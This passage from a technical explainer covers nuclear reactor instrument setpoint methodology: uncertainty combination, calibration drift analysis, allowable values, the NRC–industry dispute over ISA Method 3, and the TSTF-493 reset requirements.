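limiting trip setpoint = 2,410 − 4 − 9.9 = 2,396.1 psig

The one-sided method raises the limiting trip setpoint by about 2 psi. The nominal setpoint is acceptable under either method, and the difference is smaller than the 4 psi the example allows for a single bias. The difference matters more for a channel with large random errors and little room above normal operation. NuScale argued that the stricter limit would reduce operating margins and could cause more needless shutdowns, which the NRC had not considered in its regulatory analysis.

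Hutchins also argued that the 95/95 criterion describes how well engineers know the instrument's errors, not how far the setpoint should be from the analytical limit. This is statistically correct, since an owner could establish the size of the errors to the 95/95 standard and then choose a setpoint with a 5 percent or a 0.1 percent chance of a late trip. The 59-run bound in accident analysis also leaves up to 5 percent of cases beyond it, and Hutchins noted that the NRC had approved several statistical safety analyses on a similar basis.

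In their draft replies, NRC staff denied introducing a new requirement. They said the agency had never set a number for this probability. The 2.5 percent followed from the ISA standard, which requires the limiting trip setpoint to be at least the total loop uncertainty away from the analytical limit. Engineers calculate that total from errors stated as plus or minus some amount, so it is two-sided. The staff conceded that a factor of 1.645 would give a 95 percent probability of tripping in time, and that the NRC had accepted one-sided setpoints before. They did not plan to reopen those approvals but did not regard them as a precedent for every future application.

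They also made an informal estimate for the whole protection system. When two of four channels must agree, the trip comes late only if at least three channels are late. If each channel independently has a chance *p* of being late:

chance of a late trip = 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴

This gives a chance of about 1 in 16,300 when *p* is 2.5 percent and about 1 in 2,080 when it is 5 percent, which matches the staff's 7.85-fold increase. The staff considered this increase too large for "casual acceptance". But the calculation depends on the channels being independent. If all four shared the same error, the chance would only double, from 2.5 to 5 percent. The true increase is probably in between, and the shared error would be a much bigger problem than the choice of factor.

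NEI had the better argument about what the 95/95 criterion means, though the NRC's reading of the ISA formula was better supported. The 2018 standard still applies 95/95 to each random error and to their combination. The NRC's 2021 summary of these requirements doesn't mention any permitted chance of passing the analytical limit.

### When there are too few data

For some errors, owners cannot get close to 30 readings. Tests for earthquakes and accident conditions are expensive and may damage the instrument, so a manufacturer may test only a few units. Southern Nuclear, a plant owner whose comments Hutchins included, reported that companies often had to buy many more components just to have enough to test, and that the cost sometimes kept them from choosing the best option for safety.

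Suppose a manufacturer shakes three transmitters on a test table and their readings shift by −3, 2 and 4 psi. The average is 1 psi and the standard deviation is 3.6 psi. With three readings, *k* is 9.92, so the tolerance interval runs from about −35 to 37 psi. Either end is farther from zero than the whole 25 psi gap in the worked example. The interval is this wide mostly because three tests give a poor estimate of the spread. NRC staff acknowledged that strict use of the criterion could push some setpoints into the range of normal operation.

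Some commenters suggested treating the largest error in such a test as three standard deviations. Because the other terms are stated at two standard deviations, the engineer would then enter only two-thirds of that error, so the 4 psi in the example would become 2.7 psi. The staff saw no obvious justification for the reduction and preferred to use the largest error unaltered. Even unaltered, the largest of three errors is a weak statistical bound, because by Wilks' formula it covers 95 percent of the population with only 14 percent confidence.

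If the data cannot support a statistical estimate at the 95/95 level, the 2018 ISA standard requires the engineer to determine an upper bound on the error, called a **bounding term**, and document its basis. In the passage the NRC quotes, the bound "shall be treated as a 95/95 term in the uncertainty analysis". The 2014 draft had already called for bounding estimates for earthquake and post-accident errors, with supporting analyses. In later replies, the staff called 95/95 a desirable goal rather than a necessary condition, and explained that by "justification" they meant a record of the reasoning, not a formal analysis.

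### What can justify a bound

The strongest basis for an error bound is a physical or logical limit. A digital converter cannot round a reading by more than half a step, so no sample is needed to bound its rounding error. A manufacturer's screening can be nearly as good. If the factory tests every transmitter and rejects any that is off by more than 4 psi, that bound applies to every unit sold, apart from errors in the factory test and changes after delivery.

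Tests under harsher conditions than those expected at the plant also help, provided that the error grows with the severity of the conditions. An engineer could then argue that a 4 psi error in a violent shaking test bounds the error in a milder earthquake. This argument does not cover differences between transmitters, so the engineer also needs a reason to believe that the units are alike, such as a common design whose response to shaking is well understood.

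Experience can support a bound on errors that occur in normal operation. One industry commenter asked what problem the NRC was trying to solve with statistical proof, since every calibration already checks those errors to some degree. The NRC also wanted owners to monitor calibration results and correct any assumption that proved wrong. But routine calibration never exposes a transmitter to an earthquake or to accident heat. Errors from those conditions tend to have the least test data, and a bad bound on them could go unnoticed until the trip was needed.

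### Whether a judgment belongs under the square root

A bound limits how large an error can be, but calling the bound a 95/95 term does not show that the error meets the conditions for combining errors by the square root of the sum of their squares.

In the worked example, sensor drift is 1.0 percent of span, or 8 psi. Suppose that this figure is a bound based on judgment. If the drift is as likely to be high as low and is usually small, entering 8 psi as two standard deviations is cautious. But if every transmitter of this model drifts 8 psi low, the drift is really a bias. The other five random errors combine to 8.9 psi, and the total becomes:

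total loop uncertainty = 8.9 + 8 + 4 = 20.9 psi

The original calculation gives 16 psi. The limiting trip setpoint would drop from 2,394 to about 2,389 psig, though the bound was correct in both cases.

An engineer can therefore put a bound based on judgment under the square root if there are separate reasons to treat the error as random, centred on zero and independent. Otherwise, the engineer should add the bound directly, which the 2018 standard permits for terms that are dependent, not random or not normally distributed. In Arnholt's sample calculation for the mPower reactor, one deliberately high estimate dominates the total, so 95 percent confidence in the total depends on how well that estimate is justified. Any AI trigger that relied on bounds would have the same weakness.

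## Drift and calibration records

Sensor drift is the largest random error in the worked example, at 1.0 percent of span, or 8 psi. Without special tests, owners can learn more about drift than about most other errors, because technicians record what they find at every calibration. An old plant may have decades of these records.

### What the difference between two calibrations contains

A calibration record has two sets of readings. The as-found values are the instrument's readings before the technician adjusts it, and the as-left values are its readings afterwards. To estimate drift, engineers compare each calibration with the one before:

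observed drift = as-found value − previous as-left value

Only part of this difference is drift in the strict sense. In its 2014 draft, the NRC called the difference "deviation" and noted that true drift is generally measurable only under strictly controlled laboratory conditions. At a plant, at least three other errors enter the difference:

- **Test equipment.** The technician relies on a gauge and a meter both times. The worked example allows 4 psi for their error. If the errors at the two calibrations are independent, a transmitter that has not drifted at all could still appear to have moved by √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 psi. An error that stays the same both times cancels out.
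- **Temperature.** If a transmitter shifts by 1 percent of span per 100 °F and the room is 20 °F warmer at the second calibration, the reading moves by 0.2 percent of span, or 1.6 psi.
- **Setting error.** The as-left value is also a reading, which the technician may round, and the adjustment may settle slightly afterwards. If an engineer subtracts the nominal value instead of the recorded as-left value, any offset that the technician left in place also counts as drift.

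An engineer who enters observed drift in a setpoint calculation and then adds separate terms for test equipment and temperature counts some errors twice, because the observed drift already includes them.

### A drift study at the Bruce plants

Russomanno, Basu and Rennick, in *Calculation of Instrument Loop Errors in Special Safety Systems of CANDU Reactors*, describe a drift study at Bruce A and B, two Canadian plants. They collected calibration sheets going back to the start of operation and entered them in a database. Their published sample includes a transmitter whose output runs from 4 to 20 milliamps (mA), a span of 16 mA. At the middle of its range, the records give these results:

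| Days between calibrations | Previous as-left (mA) | As-found (mA) | Observed drift (% of span) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,080 | 12.00 | 12.16 | +1.0 |
| 803 | 11.96 | 11.86 | −0.6 |
| 534 | 12.00 | 12.10 | +0.6 |
| 181 | 12.00 | 11.86 | −0.9 |

The transmitter drifted almost as far in six months as it had in nearly six years. The table leaves out one entry from August 1993 because it has the same ten readings as an entry dated 20 days earlier. Someone probably entered one calibration twice, and an engineer who missed this would count the same drift twice.

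Four values are too few for a statistical estimate. Their standard deviation is 0.92 percent of span, and the 95/95 tolerance factor for four values is 6.37, so the tolerance interval would be nearly 6 percent of span on either side of the average. Engineers therefore group instruments of the same kind that work in similar conditions, which gave Russomanno and colleagues more than 100 values for every group. If a group of 100 had the same standard deviation, the interval would shrink to about 2 percent of span on either side. But grouping only helps if the instruments are alike, because a few bad transmitters can go unnoticed among many good ones.

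The next step is to look for outliers, values so far from the rest that they may not belong with them. A common check is Grubbs' test, which divides a value's distance from the average by the standard deviation:

test statistic = |value − average| ÷ standard deviation

Among 100 drift values, one more than roughly 3.4 standard deviations from the average is suspicious. If the average is zero and the standard deviation is 0.4 percent of span, a drift of 1.6 percent is 4 standard deviations away. The engineer should then find out what caused it. The engineer can remove a typing error, but a transmitter that really drifted that far is evidence about how transmitters behave, and removing it makes the group look more stable than it is. Russomanno and colleagues excluded outliers before calculating the average and the spread.

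They then plotted the drift values to check whether they followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. The distribution was skewed, with a longer tail on one side, but they treated it as normal because the population was large. This reasoning is weak, because a large sample makes the average more certain but doesn't make a skewed distribution normal. They had more than 100 values, and Wilks' method requires only 93, so they could have used the range from lowest to highest as a 95/95 interval if they had kept the outliers.

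A plot of drift against the time between calibrations showed no dependence on time, so drift was classed as random. Plots like this can mislead if half the instruments drift up and half drift down, because the average stays near zero while the spread grows. Engineers need to check whether either the average or the spread changes with time.

Russomanno and colleagues calculated each error range by multiplying the standard deviation by 2, or by 1.645 if the process approaches the setpoint from only one direction. The two-sided 95/95 factor for 100 values is 2.23, so their two-sided ranges are slightly too narrow to meet that criterion.

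For the trip on low water level, the error was about 1.76 percent of span when calculated from field records and 1.10 percent from the manufacturers' figures, which may not allow for ageing or for conditions at a particular plant. The transmitter in this trip had an error of 1.72 percent of span from field data and 1.00 percent from the manufacturer. Poor test equipment does not appear to explain a significant part of that difference, though Russomanno and colleagues suggested that it might for some devices. Removing the 0.43 percent test equipment error from under the square root lowers the transmitter's field figure only to 1.67 percent. Removing it three times, once for its own term and once for each of the two readings behind every drift value, still leaves 1.55 percent.

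The records also showed a bias of about 0.65 percent of span in the isolation amplifiers, which pass a signal on while keeping two circuits electrically separate. The transmitters had almost no bias. A plus-or-minus specification would not reveal the amplifiers' bias.

### Longer fuel cycles

Technicians calibrate many transmitters only when the reactor is shut down for refuelling. When better fuel let US plants run for 24 months between refuelling shutdowns instead of 18, the owners wanted to calibrate less often too, so they had to show that the instruments would stay accurate for the extra time.

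The conditions are in the NRC's *Changes in Technical Specification Surveillance Intervals to Accommodate a 24-Month Fuel Cycle* (1991), better known as Generic Letter 91-04. Because the technical specifications let owners extend an interval by 25 percent, the NRC asked them to plan for 30 months rather than 24. It listed seven actions for instruments with safety functions:

1. Confirm from calibration records that drift has exceeded its limits only on rare occasions.
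2. Determine the drift of each make, model and range, in each application, with high probability and high confidence.
3. Do the same for an interval of 30 months.
4. Compare the projected drift with the value in the setpoint calculation, and revise the setpoint or the safety analysis if necessary.
5. Confirm that operators could still use the instruments to shut the plant down safely.
6. Check that the acceptance limits in test procedures reflect the assumptions in the setpoint and safety analyses.
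7. Set up a program to monitor drift after the change.

The last action matters because an owner with 18-month records has few, if any, examples of drift after 30 months. The NRC also said that the owner should not lengthen the interval if drift had exceeded its limits more than rarely.

Suppose the owner in the worked example has 100 drift values from 18-month intervals, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4 percent of span. The tolerance interval is 2.23 × 0.4, or about 0.9 percent either way. If drift grows in proportion to time, the interval widens to 1.5 percent either way after 30 months, more than the 1.0 percent in the setpoint calculation. Using the larger value raises the total loop uncertainty from 16 to 18.9 psi and lowers the limiting trip setpoint from 2,394 to about 2,391 psig. The nominal setpoint of 2,385 psig is still acceptable, but its margin shrinks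 from 9 to about 6 psi.

Many owners have based such studies on EPRI's report TR-103335, which explains how to test records for outliers, normality and dependence on time. The NRC's *Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025) describes how the agency responded to the report. In 1997, NRC staff found the guidance generally acceptable, with some exceptions. EPRI issued a revision in 1998 but did not submit it for review, and owners cited it anyway. In 2013, the staff told EPRI that the revision introduced a computational error, which they considered to have low safety significance. They asked EPRI to correct the error and required any owner who cited the revision to supply more information. EPRI issued a second revision in January 2014.

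The owner of Hope Creek, a plant in New Jersey, used that second revision when it applied to lengthen some test intervals from 18 to 24 months and others from 36 to 48. The NRC checked the parts of the method the owner relied on, including its outlier and regression tests, and approved the changes in July 2025. For instruments with very few records, the owner combined the manufacturer's drift and accuracy figures with the test equipment error by root-sum-square. The NRC found this consistent with the ISA standard, but the result depends on the manufacturer's figures, and such figures turned out to be too small for some devices at Bruce.

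### How drift adds up over time

Owners without enough records have to extrapolate from the manufacturer's specification. The NRC's 2021 guide gives the example of a transmitter specified to drift by no more than 0.25 percent of span in 6 months, in a plant that calibrates it every 24 months. There are four 6-month periods, and two ways to combine them:

linear: 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 percent of span

root-sum-square: √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5 percent of span

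The linear answer is right if drift has the same size and direction in every period, as it might with a slow leak or a part that gradually relaxes. Root-sum-square requires each period's change to be independent of the others and to average zero. The transmitter is then as likely to move back as to move further away, and the spread grows with the square root of time. If the changes are partly correlated, the answer lies between the two, and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of periods gives 0.79 percent.

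Drift may also not accumulate, as the Bruce plots suggested. One reason could be that much of the observed drift is test equipment error. If the test gauge is off at one calibration, the technician adjusts the transmitter to match it, and an accurate gauge at the next calibration shows a shift in the opposite direction. The drift of the Bruce transmitter in the table changed sign every time, which fits this explanation, although four intervals are too few to establish it.

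In its 2014 draft, the NRC insisted on extrapolating drift linearly, so that, in its example, 1 percent per 6 months becomes 2 percent over a year rather than the 1.4 percent that root-sum-square would give. Hutchins replied for NEI that linear extrapolation was the preferred method but could produce unreasonably large figures when the manufacturer's interval was short and the plant's was long. DTE pointed out that General Electric's approved setpoint method already allowed root-sum-square for multiple 6-month intervals.

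The 2021 guide describes the dispute without choosing a method, and says that the NRC has generally accepted drift evaluations based on statistical prediction. Linear extrapolation is the better default when an owner has no records, because a specification doesn't establish whether drift in one period is independent of drift in the next. An owner with good records can test for independence instead. In the worked example, if the 1.0 percent for sensor drift came from linear extrapolation, switching methods would reduce it to 0.5 percent and raise the limiting trip setpoint by only about 2 psi.

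### The as-found tolerance

Engineers also use drift estimates to judge whether an instrument is working properly. The as-found tolerance is the largest change they expect between two tests. Industry guidance quoted in GE-Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *GEH Methodology for Implementing TSTF-493 Revision 4* (2011) allows them to calculate this tolerance as the root-sum-square of the device's accuracy, its projected drift and the errors in using the test equipment.

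In the worked example, the routine setpoint test covers only the electronics in the rack, so the sensor's errors play no part. Rack accuracy, rack drift and test equipment error are 0.5 percent of span each, or 4 psi:

as-found tolerance = √(4² + 4² + 4²) = ±6.9 psi

The as-left tolerance is how far from the nominal setpoint a technician may leave the setting. It excludes drift because no time has passed since the adjustment. Here it can be at most √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 psi.

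If a test finds the setting within the as-left tolerance around 2,385 psig, the technician only records it. If it is outside that band but within the as-found tolerance, the technician resets it. If it is beyond the as-found tolerance, the technician resets it and someone must evaluate whether the channel is working before it goes back into service. If the setting is past the allowable value, the channel is inoperable until technicians reset it and complete any necessary evaluation.

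The tolerance applies in both directions. A setting of 2,377 psig would trip the reactor early, which is safe, but the channel has moved 8 psi when the engineers expected no more than 6.9. A component may be failing, and it could push the setting the other way next time. The drift figure in the setpoint calculation may also be wrong.

In a 2014 draft, the NRC asked for a tolerance that covers 95 percent of the changes expected in a healthy channel. A healthy channel would therefore exceed the tolerance in about 5 percent of tests, or about once in five years if tested every three months. Because these would be false alarms, the NRC allowed occasional exceedances, provided they were neither too large nor too frequent. Four exceedances in five years would be suspicious, because a healthy channel would have less than a 2 percent chance of that many.

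Under the draft's preferred method, engineers measure the change from the previous as-left value. Suppose a technician leaves the setting at 2,388 psig and finds it at 2,381 psig at the next test. It has moved 7 psi, which is outside the tolerance, but an engineer who compared it with the nominal setpoint would find a difference of only 4 psi and miss the change. Comparing with the nominal setpoint can also cause false alarms. A setting that moves from 2,388 to 2,393 psig has changed by only 5 psi but is 8 psi from nominal. The NRC allowed comparison with the nominal setpoint under certain conditions, including that the as-left tolerance be smaller than the as-found tolerance.

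### Why caution points in opposite directions

Engineers would rather overestimate the errors when they place a setpoint, because a larger allowance makes the trip act earlier. When they judge a test, they would rather underestimate them, because a generous as-found tolerance lets a faulty channel pass.

If engineers double the allowance for rack drift from 4 to 8 psi to be safe, the as-found tolerance grows from 6.9 to 9.8 psi. If a fault moves the setting by 8 psi on top of its normal variation, the chance of detecting it in one test falls from about 62 percent to 30 percent, assuming the normal variation follows a bell curve.

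In its comments on the 2014 draft, Duke Energy defended root-sum-square extrapolation by arguing that linear extrapolation can make the as-found tolerance so large that it hides a deteriorating instrument. The argument is sound for the tolerance, but it does not justify a smaller drift allowance in the setpoint calculation. An owner can use a high drift estimate in the setpoint calculation and a low one for the tolerance. A footnote in the 2018 ISA standard, which the NRC quoted in its 2021 guide, similarly notes that conservative estimates of total uncertainty tend to be larger, while conservative test tolerances tend to be smaller.

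The difference also matters when an owner installs more accurate equipment. Under the 2014 draft, the owner could keep the old margin between the analytical limit and the limiting trip setpoint, since an overly large margin does not reduce safety. But the owner was expected to tighten the as-found tolerance or explain why it did not need to change.

### Online monitoring in place of fixed intervals

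*A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes two drawbacks of calibrating on a fixed schedule. Technicians calibrate many transmitters that don't need it, and may leave a valve in the wrong position afterwards. A transmitter that goes out of calibration soon after a test may also stay that way until the next one. According to EPRI, fewer calibrations would also expose workers to less radiation.

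Online monitoring compares readings that the plant computer already stores. Suppose the four pressure transmitters in the worked example read 2,235, 2,236, 2,234 and 2,243 psig. The average is 2,237 psig, and the last transmitter reads 6 psi above it. If the limit for deviation from the average is 5 psi, technicians calibrate only that transmitter at the next shutdown.

The NRC issued its safety evaluation of an EPRI report on online monitoring in July 2000, according to EPRI's *On-Line Monitoring* (2002). A later EPRI report, in the NRC's files, describes a plant owner that used online monitoring to extend the calibration intervals of safety-related transmitters and hoped to eventually cover nearly 2,500 transmitters. EPRI called this the first commercial use of the technology in more than a decade.

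In July 2020, Analysis and Measurement Services Corporation (AMS), which sells monitoring services, asked the NRC to review its method for identifying which pressure, level and flow transmitters need a calibration check. According to AMS, the NRC approved the method in August 2021.

The main weakness of comparing transmitters with one another is that they may all drift together. If all four read 6 psi low, they agree and the comparison doesn't reveal the error. The NRC's *Set Point Drift in Instrumentation* acknowledges that identical instruments measuring the same variable under the same conditions would not drift independently. An owner can check for shared drift by calibrating one of the four against an outside standard at each shutdown, in rotation. Readings taken during steady operation are also near 2,235 psig, so they give little direct evidence of accuracy at the 2,385 psig setpoint.

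Less frequent calibration also weakens the case for dropping response time tests, because that case depends on calibration revealing most faults that slow a sensor. AMS addressed this in its answers to the NRC by adding step-by-step instructions for detecting dynamic failures as well as calibration drift.

Plants still use fixed intervals. In 2024, almost three years after the AMS approval, Hope Creek's owner applied for longer ones, relying on the 1991 letter. For newer digital equipment, Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) still finds gaps in the guidance on how far owners may use self-diagnostics and online monitoring to justify longer test intervals.

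## Allowable values and the dispute over ISA Method 3

An owner can learn from calibration records how far settings usually move between tests. After each test, the owner must also decide whether the channel, as the technicians found it, could still have tripped the reactor in time. Most US technical specifications base this decision on the allowable value, the least conservative setting at which technicians may find a channel and still count it as operable.

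From 2002, the NRC and the industry disagreed about how to calculate this value. In the worked example, the disagreement is over less than 5 psi. It led to the larger question of whether a plant's licence requires technicians to reset a channel that has drifted but still passes its test.

### What the rack test leaves out

The routine test covers only the electronics in the rack, so it can reveal rack drift and rack inaccuracy, mixed with the test equipment's error, but not the sensor's errors or the bias. In a handout for a meeting with the NRC, NEI (2003) called the first group "measured error" and the second "unmeasured error."

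In the worked example, the tested allowance is 6.9 psi, the same as the as-found tolerance. The sensor's random errors and the bias make up the other group:

untested allowance = √(8² + 4² + 4²) + 4 = 9.8 + 4 = 13.8 psi

Together the two allowances come to 20.7 psi, but the total loop uncertainty is 16 psi. The random errors in the two groups are independent, so engineers combine 6.9 and 9.8 psi by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives 12 psi instead of 16.7, and adding the 4 psi bias brings the total to 16 psi.

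The sum of the two allowances is therefore 4.7 psi larger than the gap between the analytical limit and the limiting trip setpoint. To put an allowable value in that gap, an engineer has to lower the setpoint, reduce the allowance for tested errors, or reduce the allowance for untested ones.

### Three places to find 4.7 psi

In 1994, ISA set out three methods in Part II of its setpoint standard. Part II is a recommended practice, which gives advice rather than requirements. The NRC considers it useful but has never endorsed any version of it.

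Under Method 1, engineers start at the analytical limit, subtract the untested allowance to get the allowable value, and then subtract the tested allowance to get the setpoint:

allowable value = 2,410 − 13.8 = 2,396 psig

trip setpoint = 2,410 − 13.8 − 6.9 = 2,389 psig

Under Method 2, they calculate the allowable value in the same way but subtract the total loop uncertainty from the analytical limit to get the setpoint:

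trip setpoint = 2,410 − 16 = 2,394 psig

Under Method 3, they calculate the setpoint as in Method 2 and then add the tested allowance to it:

allowable value = 2,394 + 6.9 = 2,401 psig

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip setpoint (psig) | 2,389 | 2,394 | 2,394 |
| Allowable value (psig) | 2,396 | 2,396 | 2,401 |
| Room for tested errors (psi) | 6.9 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Room for untested errors (psi) | 13.8 | 13.8 | 9.1 |

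Method 1 leaves full room for both groups of errors but reduces the owner's operating room by 4.7 psi. Method 2 keeps the higher setpoint, but its allowable value is so close to the setpoint that healthy equipment often fails the test. If the tested errors follow a bell curve, a channel set at 2,394 psig would be past the allowable value of 2,396 psig in about one test in four. Method 3 also keeps the setpoint high and reduces that share to about one in 44. However, its allowable value is only 9 psi from the analytical limit, which is less than the 13.8 psi needed to cover the untested errors.

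The nominal setpoint of 2,385 psig is acceptable under all three methods. A healthy channel set there would exceed 2,396 psig in only about one in 1,600 tests, so this owner does not need Method 3. The choice of method matters to owners whose setpoints are close to the limit.

### Which value is the legal setting

Part of the disagreement came from the regulations, which require a limiting safety system setting without identifying it as the setpoint or the allowable value. NEI's 2003 handout traces how the answer varied with the format of a plant's technical specifications, using Westinghouse plants as examples:

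| Format | Legal setting | Use of the allowable value |
|---|---|---|
| Custom, one column | Trip setpoint | None listed |
| Standard, two columns | Trip setpoint | Test criterion |
| Standard, five columns | Trip setpoint | Test criterion; if a channel exceeds it, the owner reassesses the channel with figures from three of the columns |
| Improved, one or two columns | Setpoint, allowable value or both, depending on the plant | May itself be the legal setting |

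ISA's 1994 standard allowed the same choice. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert committee that advises the NRC, described the disagreement over it in a 1999 letter, *Proposed Final Revision 3 to Regulatory Guide 1.105*. NRC staff had designated the allowable value as the legal setting in the standard technical specifications. Westinghouse argued that only the trip setpoint could be the legal setting, because technicians control a channel's setting when they finish a test but not the setting they find when they start. In Westinghouse's view, a plant can keep running after a test only because the technicians have left the setting within a small tolerance of the nominal setpoint.

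According to the committee, everyone agreed at the time that this was not a safety issue. The staff did not rule out Westinghouse's reading in the 1999 guide. The committee also blamed earlier setpoint problems partly on the lack of a consistent definition of the allowable value.

Westinghouse had the better argument, because a setting is something technicians choose. The consequences of the staff's designation became clear later. If a plant's specifications list only the allowable value, its licence limits what the setting may be when technicians check it, but doesn't specify what it must be when they finish.

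### The NRC's objection to Method 3

In September 2002, while reviewing one plant's licence amendment application, the NRC raised a concern that some of the methods in Part II could produce allowable values that were not conservative enough. By the October 2003 meeting, NRC staff had stated that the allowable value protects the analytical limit, while the industry had stated that the trip setpoint does.

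The staff explained their reasoning in a problem statement and a presentation in June 2004. NEI (2004) quoted two premises from them and disputed both.

Before a test, nobody knows how far the rack's setting has moved, so engineers treat the movement as a random error. One premise of the staff's argument was that once a test has measured the movement, an owner should treat it as a bias and add it to the errors that the test did not measure. Suppose technicians find the setting at 2,401 psig, which is 7 psi above the limiting trip setpoint. It makes no sense to let that 7 psi partly cancel against the sensor's errors, as the square-root rule does for errors that are still unknown.

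The other premise was that the setting should be assumed to lie at the least cautious value that the owner would accept. Under Method 3, that is the allowable value. Putting the premises together gives:

2,400.9 + 13.8 = 2,414.7 psig

A channel that barely passes its test could therefore trip 4.7 psi beyond the analytical limit, even if every untested error is within its allowance. Under Methods 1 and 2, the same sum comes to exactly 2,410 psig.

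While its setting is at the Method 3 allowable value, a channel has about a 15 percent chance of tripping late, compared with about 2 percent at the allowable value from Methods 1 and 2. These figures assume normal distributions and ignore the test equipment's error. In the staff's view, a test that passes a channel at the Method 3 value does not show that the channel was able to protect the plant.

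### The industry's reply and the MPR study

NEI called both premises "fundamentally flawed" and repeated the conclusions of a paper it had sent the NRC in December 2003. The setpoint calculation shows that the trip setpoint gives reasonable assurance of action before the analytical limit. The allowable value only marks the edge of the range that technicians should expect to find in a test. If a setting is beyond it, the equipment has probably not behaved as the engineers predicted. Method 3 is a natural way to calculate the allowable value because it starts from the setpoint and adds the errors that could appear in the test.

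The premise about measured values is sound for a single channel at the moment of the test. The assumption that the setting is at the allowable value is much weaker. If technicians leave the channel at 2,394 psig, it will usually be within a few psi of that value at the next test, and sometimes below it. Averaged over all the places where it might be, the chance of a late trip is:

margin for random error = 2,410 − 2,394 − 4 = 12 psi, or 2 standard deviations

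chance of a late trip = about 2.3 percent

The allowable value does not appear in this calculation. Methods 2 and 3 give the same setpoint, so they give the same protection if technicians return the channel to that setpoint after every test. The 15 percent figure is correct too, but it applies to a channel that has drifted to 2,401 psig, which is rare.

NEI also argued that changing methods would not improve safety margins and estimated the initial cost at $500,000 to more than $1 million per site. The NRC had already approved plant-specific methods that used Method 3.

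In December 2004, NEI sent the NRC a review by the engineering firm MPR Associates, which had tested Method 3 with a Monte Carlo simulation. Such a simulation repeatedly draws a random value for each error and counts how often the result is unacceptable. MPR found no generic safety concern. The NRC's *Instrumentation, Systems, and Automation Society S67.04 Methods for Determining Trip Setpoints* (2005), a letter to NEI, reproduces the closing paragraph, which includes the sentence "The Analytical Limit is protected by the trip setpoint, not the Allowable Value".

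MPR gave two reasons besides the simulation. Owners periodically test and recalibrate the channels, and a tight recalibration tolerance keeps drift small in practice. Both reasons depend on what technicians do. A simulation that starts every interval at the setpoint can show that Method 3 is harmless under that practice, but not that owners are required to follow it.

### The NRC's answer of March 2005

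In its letter of 31 March 2005, the NRC accepted the industry's main technical claim, that what protects the safety limit is setting the trip at, or on the safe side of, a calculated setpoint that allows for the credible errors. But NRC staff pointed out that technical specifications built around the allowable value did not require this practice.

Suppose that technicians find the channel at 2,400 psig. Under Method 3, it passes. The specifications would let the owner leave it there, and the next interval's drift would start from 2,400 instead of 2,394 psig. The calculation becomes:

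margin for random error = 2,410 − 2,400 − 4 = 6 psi, or 1 standard deviation

chance of a late trip = about 16 percent

The stricter allowable value doesn't remove the problem. If technicians left a channel at 2,396 psig, which passes under Methods 1 and 2, the chance of a late trip would still be about 5 percent by the end of the next interval. Any allowable value close to the limit has this weakness because it leaves no room for later drift.

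Many owners did have procedures that told technicians to reset the channel. But those procedures were outside the technical specifications, so the licence did not require the owners to keep them.

The NRC therefore said that any general solution had to require returning the setting to the setpoint that protects the safety limit. That requirement would make the setpoint the legal setting and the dispute over Method 3 moot, so the staff saw no point in discussing the method further.

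This solution was sensible because NEI had shown that Method 3 is safe if technicians reset the channel, and the NRC asked owners to accept a duty to do so. It also settled the question of the legal setting largely as Westinghouse had wanted in 1999.

The staff also had a broader concern, similar to Tuley's objection to testing against the limiting setpoint. In the worked example, a channel left at 2,385 psig would have to move 16 psi to exceed the Method 3 allowable value. That is more than four and a half standard deviations of the tested errors, so a badly faulty rack could pass the test. The NRC therefore wanted owners to judge each result by its change from the previous as-left setting.

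NEI asked the NRC to withdraw its questions to individual owners until the industry had drafted a standard change. The NRC refused but offered interim terms. An owner with a pending application had to:

- commit to adopting the standard change once it was final;
- commit to judging tested channels by their movement from the previous as-left setting; and
- add a footnote to the specifications requiring technicians to return the setting to within a tolerance of the setpoint that protects the safety limit.

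The NRC soon applied the terms to particular plants. On 3 June 2005, it told Nuclear Management Company, which operated several reactors, that it could not finish reviewing the company's application without certain commitments and specification changes.

### Regulatory Issue Summary 2006-17

The NRC next put its position in a regulatory issue summary, a notice that explains the agency's view to all plant owners. NEI asked the agency to hold it back, arguing that the notice might limit what the industry could propose in the standard change, would add to the review fees that owners pay, and could significantly affect plant operations.

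NRC (2006) replied a week before publication. After many public meetings, the staff thought it was the right time to state a position and that doing so might help the two sides agree on the standard change. They also said that the issues raised no safety concern needing immediate action, and that a regulatory issue summary does not require owners to take specific actions or respond.

In *Regulatory Issue Summary 2006-17*, issued on 24 August 2006, the NRC staff replaced the allowable value with the as-found tolerance as the benchmark for judging a channel. The NRC later gave one historical reason for preferring the tolerance, which was that many older plants had allowable values not based on a consistent, formal analysis of the channel's errors.

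### How TSTF-493 wrote the reset into the specifications

The standard change came from the Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), an industry group that drafts model changes that many plants can adopt. Its proposal, TSTF-493, grew out of seven concepts that NEI sent to the NRC in May 2005. Under one of them, any of the Part II methods would be acceptable for calculating the allowable value once the other concepts were in place. The task force called the proposal a compromise and said the industry did not share the NRC's concern.

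The change consists mainly of two notes attached to the test requirements. One requires technicians who find a setting outside its as-found tolerance to have the channel evaluated before it returns to service. The other requires them to reset the channel to within the as-left tolerance of the limiting or nominal trip setpoint, or declare it inoperable. An owner may use a more cautious setpoint, but both tolerances must then apply around that setpoint.

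The allowable value could remain the only number in the specifications if the owner recorded the limiting or nominal setpoint in another controlled document and named that document in the note. The task force reasoned that this satisfied the rule requiring the legal setting to be in the specifications. The arrangement is a little awkward because readers of the specifications have to look elsewhere for the setpoint, which matters more than the allowable value.

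The notes applied to trips that directly protect the core or coolant pressure safety limits during anticipated operational occurrences. The task force left out equipment for which a change in the test result has little meaning:

- A mechanical limit switch either works or doesn't. If it acts at a different point, someone or something has probably moved the switch, and its response to a given position is the same as before.
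- A purely digital circuit should give the same result every time, apart from the error of the test equipment.
- Mechanical safety valves already come under an ASME test program that tracks their as-found and as-left settings.

The NRC made the fourth revision available to all plants in May 2010, in its *Notice of Availability of the Models for Plant-Specific Adoption*. Owners could choose between two options. Under Option A, they add the notes as footnotes to the affected trips. If they leave the setpoints unchanged, they don't have to submit their calculation method.

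Under Option B, the owner sets up a setpoint control program and moves the values out of the technical specifications. Once the NRC has approved the calculation method, the owner can change a setpoint without a licence amendment. This is a larger change than the footnotes, because the NRC then controls how the owner calculates the values rather than the values themselves.

### The complaint about shifting interpretations

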